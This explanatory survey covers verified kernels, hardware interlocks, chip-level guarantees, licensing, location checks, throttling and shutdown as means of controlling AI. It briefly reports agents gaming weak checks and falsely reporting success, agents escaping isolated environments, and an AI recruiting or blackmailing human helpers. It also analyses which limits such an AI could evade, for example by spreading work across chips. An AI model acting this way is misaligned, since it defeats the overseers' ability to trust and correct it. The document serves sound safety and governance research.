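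Experts also make mistakes when judging specifications. In another of Lahiri's examples, a language model wrote a specification for a program that finds the items common to two lists. It required every item in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. One way to find such gaps is to alter a correct answer and check whether the specification rejects the altered version. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3, but this specification also accepts 2 by itself.

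Specifications can also omit a requirement because nobody thought of it. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these solutions into Python and ran the usual tests, only six passed, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer, so the proofs held, but the specifications did not require the programs to be fast.

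Showing people examples can help them judge code. TiCoder finds inputs for which an AI's candidate programs give different outputs, then asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. These were small tasks, and it is much harder to find the right examples for a kernel. Klein and colleagues also concede that seL4's proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. They add that the specification is about a third as long as the C code and simpler to reason about.

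The checker can be faulty as well. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents, mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, built verified programs that check the answers of automatic solvers. The agents' own tests passed in every case, but independent reviews and further tests found serious faults. One checker could accept a false proof. Another could print the wrong verdict even though its main part had been correctly proved. One of the agents' tests had the wrong file names, so it passed without comparing the files it was meant to compare.

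Philipp also found that when the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and then reported success. So an untrusted author is acceptable only if it cannot influence the checks. Ye and colleagues copied only the permitted parts of each agent's work into a fresh version of the project. They also rejected proofs that relied on new axioms, because an agent could otherwise have added "0 = 1" as an axiom and proved anything.

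The hardware model can also contain errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official formal description of RISC-V, an open processor design, and found a bug in the description. Their theorem still depends on the corrected description, their own model of memory and devices, and the Rocq proof assistant being correct.

### What a verified platform would guarantee about an AI

Suppose an AI runs as an ordinary program on a kernel like seL4, with permission to use only its own memory and one connection to a verified filter. If the kernel proof's assumptions hold, the AI cannot alter other programs, use a device without permission or rewrite the kernel. It also cannot rewrite a shield or monitor running in another partition, and a shield's safety proof has to assume that the AI can't do this. Like a shield's guarantee, this one doesn't depend on the AI's weights, because the kernel's proof holds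 whatever the programs running on it do.

But the AI can still do harm with the access it has. In xv6, a sandboxed program can print anything on the screen without violating the kernel's guarantees, and a chatbot only needs to print text to give a user dangerous advice. If an AI has permission to control a power station, a harmful command goes through the same approved connection as a useful one, and the kernel cannot distinguish them. If someone writes a precise rule, such as a maximum voltage, a verified filter can block commands that break it.

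The red team in HACMS could destroy everything in its own partition, which was acceptable because the helicopter could fly without its camera program. Isolation is most useful when people can do without the isolated part. Isolation protects people much less from an AI that they rely on to run an important system, because the AI needs access to the system it could damage.

Existing proofs also cover only a small part of the equipment that runs a large AI model. The hardware model for xv6 includes processor cores, memory, two serial ports and a disk controller. The proofs for seL4 and xv6 do not cover the many graphics processors that a large AI model runs on, their firmware or the software that controls them. Engineers can treat the graphics processors as untrusted and restrict what they can access, but the hardware that enforces the restriction then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

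## Are hardware limits harder to get round than software rules?

The operating systems in ordinary data centres have no correctness proof like seL4's, so an AI that finds a flaw in one may be able to change any rule the system enforces. This is the main reason for putting the most important limits in circuits instead. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue for enforcement at a level that no AI can reach, however capable it becomes. The full argument for hardware has five steps:

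1. An AI may be able to change any rule that runs in the same software as the AI.
2. Nobody can rewrite a circuit remotely if software has no way to address it.
3. Changing the circuit therefore requires physical access.
4. A simple device has so few states that engineers can check them all.
5. The device fails independently of the software, so a single mistake does not disable both.

Each step is true of some devices and false of others that people also call hardware limits.

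### Rules within an AI's reach

Ordinary computers give a program the permissions of whoever started it, on the assumption that a responsible person starts every program. Ma and Forzani point out that AI agents break this assumption. An agent such as Claude Code can run commands, start other programs and edit files, and its aims may differ from those of the honest person who launched it. Taking away its permissions would make it safer but much less useful. In 2026, AI agents left test environments that their developers had isolated with software.

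But software can also protect a rule from tampering, as the seL4 kernel did when it confined the HACMS attackers to one partition of a drone's computer. The kernel relies on the processor's privileged mode, so even this was partly a hardware limit. Whether the AI can tamper with a rule matters more than whether the rule is in hardware or software. With hardware, though, engineers may be able to rule out tampering without having to trust a large body of code.

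### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The best-documented evidence for hardware limits comes from cancer treatment. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam or convert the beam into X-rays to reach deeper ones. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government files to reconstruct what went wrong.

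AECL and a French partner had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one. Both models kept the older machines' interlocks, devices that physically block a dangerous action. The Therac-20, for example, had separate circuits to monitor the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of these protections. It relied on software written by a single programmer to provide much of that protection instead.

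AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the 11 machines in use gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a faulty microswitch, altered it and told users that the machine was now safer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, and the last four overdoses came after that request.

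Two of the deaths, in Tyler, Texas, led investigators to a software error. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same error, but nobody had noticed because its interlocks had prevented any injuries. This is close to a controlled experiment, since both machines had the error but only the Therac-20 had the interlocks, although the machines also differed in other ways. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming such accidents on a single cause, and they also criticise the lack of software documentation, the manufacturer's slow response and its insistence that an overdose was impossible.

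AECL eventually gave the Therac-25 a hardware shutdown circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. The circuit works whatever caused the pulse, so it also protects patients from errors nobody has found yet. This is valuable because fixing the known errors one at a time had not made the machine safe.

*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a review written 30 years after the accidents, found that makers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants still often replaced hardware interlocks with software. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them.

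### Simple enough to check

Leveson also attributes the safety record of older machines partly to testing. When most control systems were electromechanical, engineers could test them almost exhaustively and remove design errors before use. After that, the main worry was parts wearing out.

Suppose an interlock reads two switches. One shows whether the beam is set to the high current needed for X-rays, and the other shows whether the metal target that produces the X-rays is in place. The interlock cuts the beam if the current is high and the target is missing. The switches have four combinations, so a technician can test them all in a minute. A switch can still stick, so someone has to repeat the test regularly.

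This advantage comes from simplicity, but many circuits, like Dijkstra's multiplier and the Pentium's divider, are too complex to test exhaustively. Ma and Forzani's own design would add at most about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each, to a graphics processor. This would cost the manufacturer very little, but 10,000 bits have $2^{10{,}000}$ possible states, so engineers would have to prove the design correct from its structure, as they would with a program. A two-switch interlock outside the chip is much easier to trust than a limit inside it, but it can do much less.

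### Shutdown systems and one-way links

Refineries and chemical plants use separate devices called safety instrumented systems. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, cites them as a widely used and standardised form of emergency shutdown. Suppose a control computer keeps the pressure in a tank near 10 bar. The shutdown system has its own pressure sensor, logic and valve, and closes the valve if the pressure reaches 15 bar, whatever the control computer is doing. Engineers often fit such a valve with a spring that closes it when the power fails, so cutting the power cable also triggers the shutdown.

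The benefit depends on how independent the two systems are. Suppose each fails in one out of every 1,000 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in about one situation in a million. But if a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a power cut or a mistake in a shared design document, both fail in about one situation in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

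An attacker can also disable both systems deliberately. In 2017, intruders in the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malicious software on its safety controllers. The controllers were separate from the main control system, but they were small computers that engineers could reprogram over the network. Each had a hardware limit, a physical key switch that could block reprogramming. It would probably have stopped the intruders, but staff had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming. The plant shut down when the controllers detected a fault, and investigators then found the software.

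A one-way network link, or data diode, is harder to misuse. The usual kind has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has nothing that can emit light, so no message can travel back, whatever software either computer runs. A power station can use one to send readings to its head office without giving anyone there, including an intruder, a way to send commands to the station.

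An AI developer could use a one-way link to send an AI's logs to a separate recorder. The AI could not use the link to read the recorder's contents or find out whether an attack on the recorder had worked, but it could still write misleading entries, because the link does not check what it carries. Users also need to send the AI questions and receive its answers, which requires traffic in both directions. A one-way link also restricts only the traffic on its own cable. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, got into an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, apparently on removable drives that people carried in.

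### "Hardware" that software can change

Many so-called hardware limits are firmware settings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a chip with Secure Boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. To install its own version, an AI would have to steal the signing key, deceive someone who holds it or find a flaw in the check. That is much harder than editing a configuration file in ordinary software, but the chip's circuits do not make it impossible.

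Software can also reach settings that designers meant to keep private. AMD designed a processor feature called SEV-SNP to protect a customer's virtual machine from the cloud provider's own software. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* reports that inadequate access controls let that software change an internal processor setting, and that the company has released mitigations. Like Spectre, the attack did not require physical access to the machine. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the discovery builds on an earlier software attack against the same feature.

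A circuit with no settings would avoid this problem, but nobody could correct it later. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into a chip becomes insecure, the chip has to be replaced. A fixed limit on computing speed could also become useless if developers learned to get the same results from less computing. Petrie and Aarne would therefore allow updates, but only if enough parties named in advance approve them. To change the rule, an AI would then have to deceive or compromise several organisations instead of one.

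A limit that applies only in an emergency needs a signal to switch it on. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI or a hostile person might try to block the signal. Engineers can instead make the machine run at full speed only while it keeps receiving signed permission. Blocking the permission messages would then trigger the limit, but so would a broken network connection. That might be acceptable for a research computer but dangerous for one that helps run a hospital.

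### When the adversary has the machine

The chip's owner has physical access to the device, can take as long as necessary, and can ruin a few chips while learning how they work. Trusted execution environments are the main commercial attempt to protect data in this situation. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that they separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and the customer whose data it processes. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted.

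Researchers defeated the leading versions in 2025:

- Intel designed SGX to protect a program's data from the rest of the machine, but the attacks Wiretap and Battering RAM defeated it on one generation of servers because its protection assumed that nobody would tamper with the hardware, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope.
- Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP make similar promises for whole virtual machines, but the attack TEE.fail defeated both on newer servers because they relied on the same assumption, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), like Intel's notice, declares physical attacks out of scope.

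TEE.fail also affects AI chips. According to SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's attestation for its graphics processors relies on these protected virtual machines, so the researchers broke that too. AMD had no plans to release a fix. When researchers from KU Leuven and other universities reported another physical attack, AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

Schneier objects that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to guard against. The companies can reply that they had always excluded it in their technical documents. Both points are fair, but the exclusion matters a lot for AI regulation. A cloud customer may be content to trust the provider's locks and guards, but a regulator checking how a company uses its own chips can't rely on physical security, because the company controls the building.

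The attacks are weaker evidence about an AI that acts only through a network, because they require someone to handle the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The attacks also exposed secret data and keys, whereas a circuit breaker holds no secrets and only has to cut the power at a set level.

### Which limits hold against whom

Ansari separates attackers into commercial companies, well-funded groups such as criminal organisations, and states. Companies mostly look for flaws in the software and licensing checks. Well-funded groups may also be able to attack selected chips physically, with equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories that can examine and alter individual circuits, but altering thousands of chips one at a time would be too slow and expensive even for them. Ansari is more concerned that a state might insert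 a hidden weakness at the factory, because every chip in a production run would then have it.

For AI, the list should also include an AI working remotely and an AI with human helpers at one end, and the manufacturer at the other. The table gives estimates of whether each kind of limit would hold on a machine that has it, assuming its designers made no mistakes. "State" means a state that possesses the chips.

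| Kind of limit | Remote AI | AI with human helpers | Chip's owner | State | Chip's manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the AI's own software | No | No | No | No | No |
| Verified kernel that isolates the AI | Mostly | Not if a helper can replace the kernel | No | No | No |
| Firmware that needs a signature | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Trusted execution environment | Mostly | Not if a helper can reach the machine | No | No | No |
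| Fixed circuit inside the chip | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Only if it must alter many chips | No |
| Separate breaker, interlock or one-way link | Yes | Not if a helper can reach it | No | No | Yes, if another company made it |

The case for hardware limits is strongest against a remote AI. Such an AI cannot pull out a cable or rewire a breaker, however intelligent it is, but it may be able to pay, deceive or blackmail someone who can. Once it has helpers, the limit depends on the ordinary safeguards of a bank or a weapons store, such as locked rooms, background checks and rules that require two people to be present.

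The separate devices that work well against a remote AI are almost worthless against an owner, who can remove them. A circuit deep inside the chip is better because few companies can alter one. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two levels of protection against owners. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough to check whether an owner has kept a promise. If the owner might break the promise openly, the enclosure also has to disable the chip before anyone can bypass the limit. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties, as it is for nuclear inspections, where the aim is to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible.

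Every "yes" in the table applies only to the machine that has the limit, not to a copy of the AI running elsewhere. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that people can already run compressed versions of published models on ordinary consumer computers. Smuggled chips create a similar problem. He cites a US Justice Department case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's AI chips in about seven months. Feldgoise and colleagues write that if an AI agent escapes without its developer's knowledge, stopping it may take several broad shutdowns by different organisations. Someone would first have to find out where it is running.

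### Could someone else use the limit?

A mechanism that can stop a chip might also stop it at the wrong time or on the wrong people's orders. NVIDIA makes this objection in its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management among the systems that use its processors, and argues that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single way to attack them all. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

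NVIDIA published the statement in August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The company therefore had a commercial reason to reassure customers, but security engineers have made similar objections for decades.

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls, while the government kept copies of the keys so investigators could listen in. NVIDIA says that researchers found fundamental flaws, that the store of keys was an obvious target for attackers, and that the back door undermined users' trust. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, demonstrated the best-known flaw, which let users keep the chip's encryption while making the government's copy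 of the key useless. He did not have to open the chip, which was designed to resist tampering. The circuits worked as intended, but the rules they followed contained a mistake. The government had kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not study the whole design in advance.

Petrie and Aarne reply that a limit on AI chips should be open wherever Clipper was secret. They would publish the design, let third parties confirm that each device matches it, and require several parties to approve any change to its rules. They also require that there be no back doors for surveillance or control. Anyone who wanted to disable a rival's computers would then need others to agree, possibly including the rival.

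This answers the objection to secrecy but only partly answers the objection to remote control. A published kill switch still stops hospital equipment if someone steals enough keys or if the approving governments misuse it. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to depend on chips that others could disable, and finds that nobody has worked out in detail how to share the authority to disable them. Limits that slow a chip would do less damage when misused than limits that stop it, because a full shutdown also halts harmless work on the same chip. Ma and Forzani make this argument for their own design.

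NVIDIA's objection is also weaker than the company claims. It does not apply to a breaker on the power line or a one-way link, because neither gives anyone remote control. And a chip that runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer already depends on a single secret, the signing key. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware that makes existing AI chips require regular permission to keep working. NVIDIA says its chips contain no kill switch, but anyone who could sign and install firmware for them might be able to add one. Owners therefore already have to trust the manufacturer to guard its keys, even if governments never require a kill switch.

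### What a circuit cannot judge

Hardware can limit how fast an AI works, what it has access to and how much power it uses. These limits can reduce harm even if no one understands the AI's aims. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, restricting a graphics processor's memory system cut the speed of typical AI calculations by up to 80%, so a task could take five times as long. A ten-hour cyberattack would then last about two days, which might give defenders time to stop it. The slowdown would do little about a dangerous answer that normally takes ten seconds, because the answer would still arrive in under a minute.

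Ma and Forzani leave the detection of bad behaviour to other methods. They mention the possibility of a classifier on the chip that would recognise it from the model's internal calculations, but this relies on advances in understanding those calculations. Even if a circuit made the classifier hard to switch off, its judgements could still be wrong.

Leveson found that almost all accidents involving software came from mistakes in the requirements, not in the code. Circuits can also be built to mistaken requirements, which they enforce as reliably as good ones. The shutdown circuit on the repaired Therac-25 can stop a pulse that would burn a patient, but it cannot detect that a normal dose is going to the wrong person. A counter on a DNA synthesiser could limit the machine to 10,000 letters a day, but it would allow both a harmless sequence of that length and a deadly virus.

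## Which hardware limits for AI have been designed, and which exist?

A circuit on an AI chip can measure quantities such as the number of operations, the data going in and out, the time a signal takes to arrive, and the electrical power. Engineers have published designs that use these measurements to control what a chip computes, whether and where it runs, and how fast. Most of these designs exist only on paper or in simulation. Chips already have some relevant features, but these mostly serve other purposes, such as protecting cloud customers' data.

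### What a chip computes

The broadest design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. When thousands of chips train a model together, the devices could measure the total computation like this:

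1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its own AI chip performs.
2. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt listing the operations behind that result.
3. The receiving guarantee processor checks the signature and combines the receipt with its own count.
4. When training ends, the devices sign one statement about the finished model, such as "trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations".

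The statement reveals nothing else about the model, so a company could show it to a regulator or a rival government without giving away trade secrets.

If each chip kept a single running total, some operations would be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B's total of 3,000 already includes A's 2,000, so A would add the two totals and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each device keep a separate count for every chip and, when a receipt arrives, keep the higher of the two values for each. For a million chips, this list takes up only about 30 MB.

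A developer could also hide work by feeding the results of one training run into the next and calling them ordinary data. To prevent this, the device could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has examined it or it is at least three months old. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations per run, training a model with $10^{27}$ operations would require ten runs with a three-month wait between each, which would take more than two years.

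Receipts could support many other claims. They could include hashes, short fingerprints that anyone can recompute from the original data, so that a developer could later prove which data it had used. The device could run a safety test on a model while hiding the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. Receipts could also help to show that something did not happen. For example, if a data centre can perform $10^{25}$ operations a month and its receipts account for $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ of them, at most $10^{23}$ are left for a secret training run.

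The device can also enforce rules by blocking any step that would break them. The owner alone could set the rules, or every change could require signatures from a group of states. If sensors in the enclosure detect an intrusion, a separate circuit erases the signing keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. This circuit is isolated from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

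But receipts describe only calculations, so the device cannot tell, for example, whether someone using an AI to search a program for security flaws wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Developers could also get around a limit on model size by combining several smaller models that each obey it, although Petrie and colleagues expect the result to be less capable than one large model. They also expect FlexHEG to govern only the biggest projects, because determined people will always find some chips without it.

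Petrie and Aarne divide the unsolved engineering into four projects:

| Project | What it has to achieve | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Reveal tampering without getting in the way of cooling and repairs | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Resist attacks and be open to outside inspection | 12–44 |
| Record of the computation | Describe accurately what many chips did together | About 24 |
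| Automatic checks | Decide whether the record satisfies a rule | 4 for simple rules, 10 or more for harder ones |

This adds up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, which is not much for the chip industry. The main uncertainty is whether the parts would fit into working data centres. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the sealed enclosure, and technicians could not open the enclosure to repair the chip. A complete record of the computation on 100,000 chips would grow by about a gigabyte every second, too fast for each device to keep its own copy for long. Sealed enclosures already protect small cryptographic devices, and in April 2025 four products held the top rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into even the best of them.

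David Dalrymple, who later designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, originally imagined FlexHEG as a device that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not work this way, because many safety rules are too imprecise for a device to check and nobody would have good reason to trust a new device without occasional physical inspections. FlexHEG could make inspections less intrusive, but at first it could not replace them.

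### Permission to run

Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless it regularly receives a new licence. A licensing authority digitally signs each licence with a private key that only it holds, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits.

1. The chip generates a random number and gives it to its owner.
2. The owner sends the number to the authority, which returns a signed licence containing that number and an allowance of computing.
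3. The chip checks the signature and the number. Since the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence.
4. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

The owner can deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.

Ansari describes a detailed design by James Petrie that spreads thousands of small copies of the licence-checking circuit across a chip. Each copy controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, so an attacker who disables one copy still has to deal with the rest. A copy needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand copies would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have room for defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

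A gentler version from the research organisation RAND would let an unlicensed chip continue at 1% of its normal performance, so a job that normally takes a day would take over three months. But for work that divides easily, 100 such chips could still do as much as one licensed chip.

It is difficult to choose how long a licence should last. With a three-month licence, the authority may have to wait three months for a chip to stop, which is useless against a cyberattack that lasts a few hours. A chip with a one-hour licence would stop quickly, but it would also stop if the supply of licences were interrupted. If the licence counts operations instead of time, an owner can leave chips idle and save up their allowances. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to deal with this.

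Intel has already used the basic technique commercially in Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor features for paying customers. But a government whose chips a rival could switch off has much more reason to attack the licence check than a company that might save some money by cheating. Ansari therefore thinks that licensing could build on existing security features fairly soon, but that a version able to resist states needs more research.

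### Where a chip runs

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends it back. If the reply arrives after a time $t$ and $c$ is the speed of light, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

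$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}.$$

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a landmark in Frankfurt receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 7,800 kilometres from Frankfurt, would need at least 52 milliseconds to reply.

The bound is usually loose because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom take a straight route, and because every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 kilometres to the bound. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer as long as the key stays inside the chip. If the owner extracts the key, a computer in Frankfurt can answer for a chip in Beijing. The method therefore locates the key, and its security depends on how well the chip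 protects that key.

This is one of the cheapest proposals. According to an estimate Ansari cites, a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, and existing chips could take part with new software. The network would usually identify the country a chip is in but not the building, which may be enough to check whether someone has smuggled the chip abroad.

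Designers can also turn the check into a limit by making the chip restrict itself when it cannot confirm that it is in an allowed place. Whoever runs the landmarks could then disable a chip by refusing to answer it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips contact landmarks anonymously and accept answers from landmarks run by several states, so that no one government could target a rival's chips.

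### How fast a chip runs

Permission and location checks usually either allow a chip to run or block it entirely. In a July 2026 study from Princeton University, Ma and Forzani looked for ways to slow AI down while leaving the rest of the chip usable. A graphics processor, or GPU, keeps a model's weights in a large main memory and copies the numbers it will need soon into the L2 cache, which all its processing cores share. Each core also has its own small memory.

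The researchers tested ten possible limits on a simulated NVIDIA A100, using calculations of the same sizes as those in three language models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B). They recommended the four in the table. The table gives the losses when a resource is cut to one-eighth of normal or, for the delay, when it is made eight times as long.

| What the limit changes | Speed lost reading the prompt | Speed lost generating text | Added flip-flops | Clock cycles to settle |
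|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Delay of the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not given |
| Rate of replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Access to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% | 0 | About 5,000 |

The first two rows are near opposites because language models work in two stages. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so a 4,096-token prompt uses each weight 4,096 times. Many cores need the same blocks of numbers, and the cache saves them from fetching those blocks repeatedly from main memory. In a smaller cache, new blocks replace old ones before the cores have finished with them. A longer delay hardly matters at this stage, because the cores have plenty of other calculations to do while they wait.

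When generating text, the model produces one token at a time for each user, so even a chip serving 128 users at once uses each weight only 128 times before moving on to the next. The cache can save much less work at this stage, so its size hardly matters. But the cores also have too little calculation to do while they wait, so a longer delay slows them directly. To slow both stages severely, a chip would need at least two of the limits.

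The circuits for all four limits together would add only about 26,000 flip-flops to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The limits also act quickly, since 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds at the A100's speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second. (The study gives about 50 milliseconds, which seems to be an error in the units.) The cache takes longest to settle because blocks already in the forbidden part remain usable until new ones replace them.

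Ma and Forzani also ran six ordinary GPU programs, including scientific calculations and graphics. The cache limits slowed these programs much less than they slowed the language models. So did the limit on the cores' own memory, except in one physics calculation that also relies on that memory. Switching off some of the cores slowed nearly everything. But even the memory limits would slow a language model that advises doctors as much as one that is attacking a bank.

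An AI could try to rewrite its own code to suit the slower chip. Ma and Forzani think it would gain little, because the code they tested already adapts to the hardware available. It could also switch to a smaller model, but they would count that as a success, since the aim is to reduce the AI's abilities. Spreading the work over more chips seems a better strategy. Five chips each slowed by 80% can do roughly the work of one normal chip, if the work divides easily.

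The results come from a simulator and cover running a language model but not training one. Switching takes one clock cycle, but the design does not specify how to detect that an AI needs slowing.

Some existing chips have similar features. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU divides a chip's cores and memory among several users, and Intel's Cache Allocation Technology reserves parts of a cache for particular programs. GPUs can also lower their clock speed to save power. But system software controls these features, so an AI that took over the system could undo the limits they set.

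### Power and shutdown

In an emergency, people may want to stop an AI completely. Feldgoise and colleagues, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explained in November 2026 that people could do this at many levels, from the power supply to the software that lets an AI act online. Each level has an owner who is technically able to carry out the shutdown and who may not be the AI's developer. The table gives examples.

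| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who would usually act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and chips | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | Data-centre operator |
| Network | Block one address | Cut the links between many addresses | Network operator |
| Access to the model | Suspend one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone | Developer or cloud company |

Off switches for AI largely exist already. Every data centre can cut its own power, and cloud companies routinely suspend customers. The difficulty is choosing the right switch. If a criminal is using a commercial chatbot, the developer can close the account without affecting other customers. In other cases, someone first has to work out where the problem comes from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who can do that, and how to confirm that it worked. Lawmakers have proposed requiring such switches, but an order to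 use one helps little until someone has answered these questions.

An AI is much harder to shut down when there are many copies of it. If it is running in 20 data centres and each shutdown order has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all 20 copies stop is only about 36%. Any surviving copy could then spread again.

Training can also be spread out. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents linked at ordinary internet speeds. In the INTELLECT-1 project, the computers exchanged their results only once every 38 minutes. No single operator can stop a project like this, and its network traffic is easier to disguise than that of a normal data centre. Nobody yet knows whether the method can work for the most advanced models.

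### Twenty mechanisms compared

Ansari, of the University of Chester, reviewed the published proposals in April 2026 and grouped them into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. He rated each on a four-point scale of readiness, sometimes giving different versions of a mechanism different ratings. Some examples:

| Readiness | Examples |
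|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near term | Location checks by software, registers of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Secure operation counters, proofs of how a model was trained, FlexHEG, off-switches inside chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' keys to start, limits on communication built into chips |

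His main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are among the least mature, partly because treaties have stricter requirements. A national regulator can inspect a company's records and punish it for lying, so billing data may be enough. Governments that distrust each other need evidence the other side can't fake, and they want to keep their own secrets. Secure counters and proofs of training could meet both needs but aren't ready.

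The simpler tools have gaps. Training the BLOOM language model drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. A power meter can easily detect that, but it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation that draws as much power. Classifiers that also use network and processor data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against people trying to disguise their work.

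Ansari based his ratings on public documents, so they could miss progress inside companies or secret government programmes. Under a treaty, governments could start monitoring data centres without waiting for new chips, by combining site visits, records and satellite images much as nuclear inspectors already do. However, site visits are labour-intensive and cannot show what the chips do between visits.

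### What chip makers ship

The H100 already has several of the parts these designs need, including signed firmware, attestation and operation counters. According to Ansari, NVIDIA also fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory. But attestation does not stop the chip's owner from running something else.

Using these features to verify a large training run is harder. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA's protected mode did not yet work across multiple servers, while the largest models train on thousands of chips. NVIDIA had said it would extend the protection in later products. A year later, Ansari still listed the lack of multi-server support as the central limitation, though he relied on Petrie and Aarne's 2025 account.

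Location checks are closer to ordinary use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that can estimate a chip's location from signal delays, and would offer it first for its Blackwell chips. The software could help an honest company track its chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

### Chips already sold

New circuits do nothing for the AI chips already in data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all the leading designs. It would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start. For existing chips, they discuss several quicker but weaker options:

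- **Seals and cameras** could show inspectors that someone has opened a server, but they do not restrict what the server does.
- **A new network card** could contain the guarantee processor, since messages to other servers normally pass through the card. It would see less of what happens inside each server, and the data centre's owner would have to cooperate.
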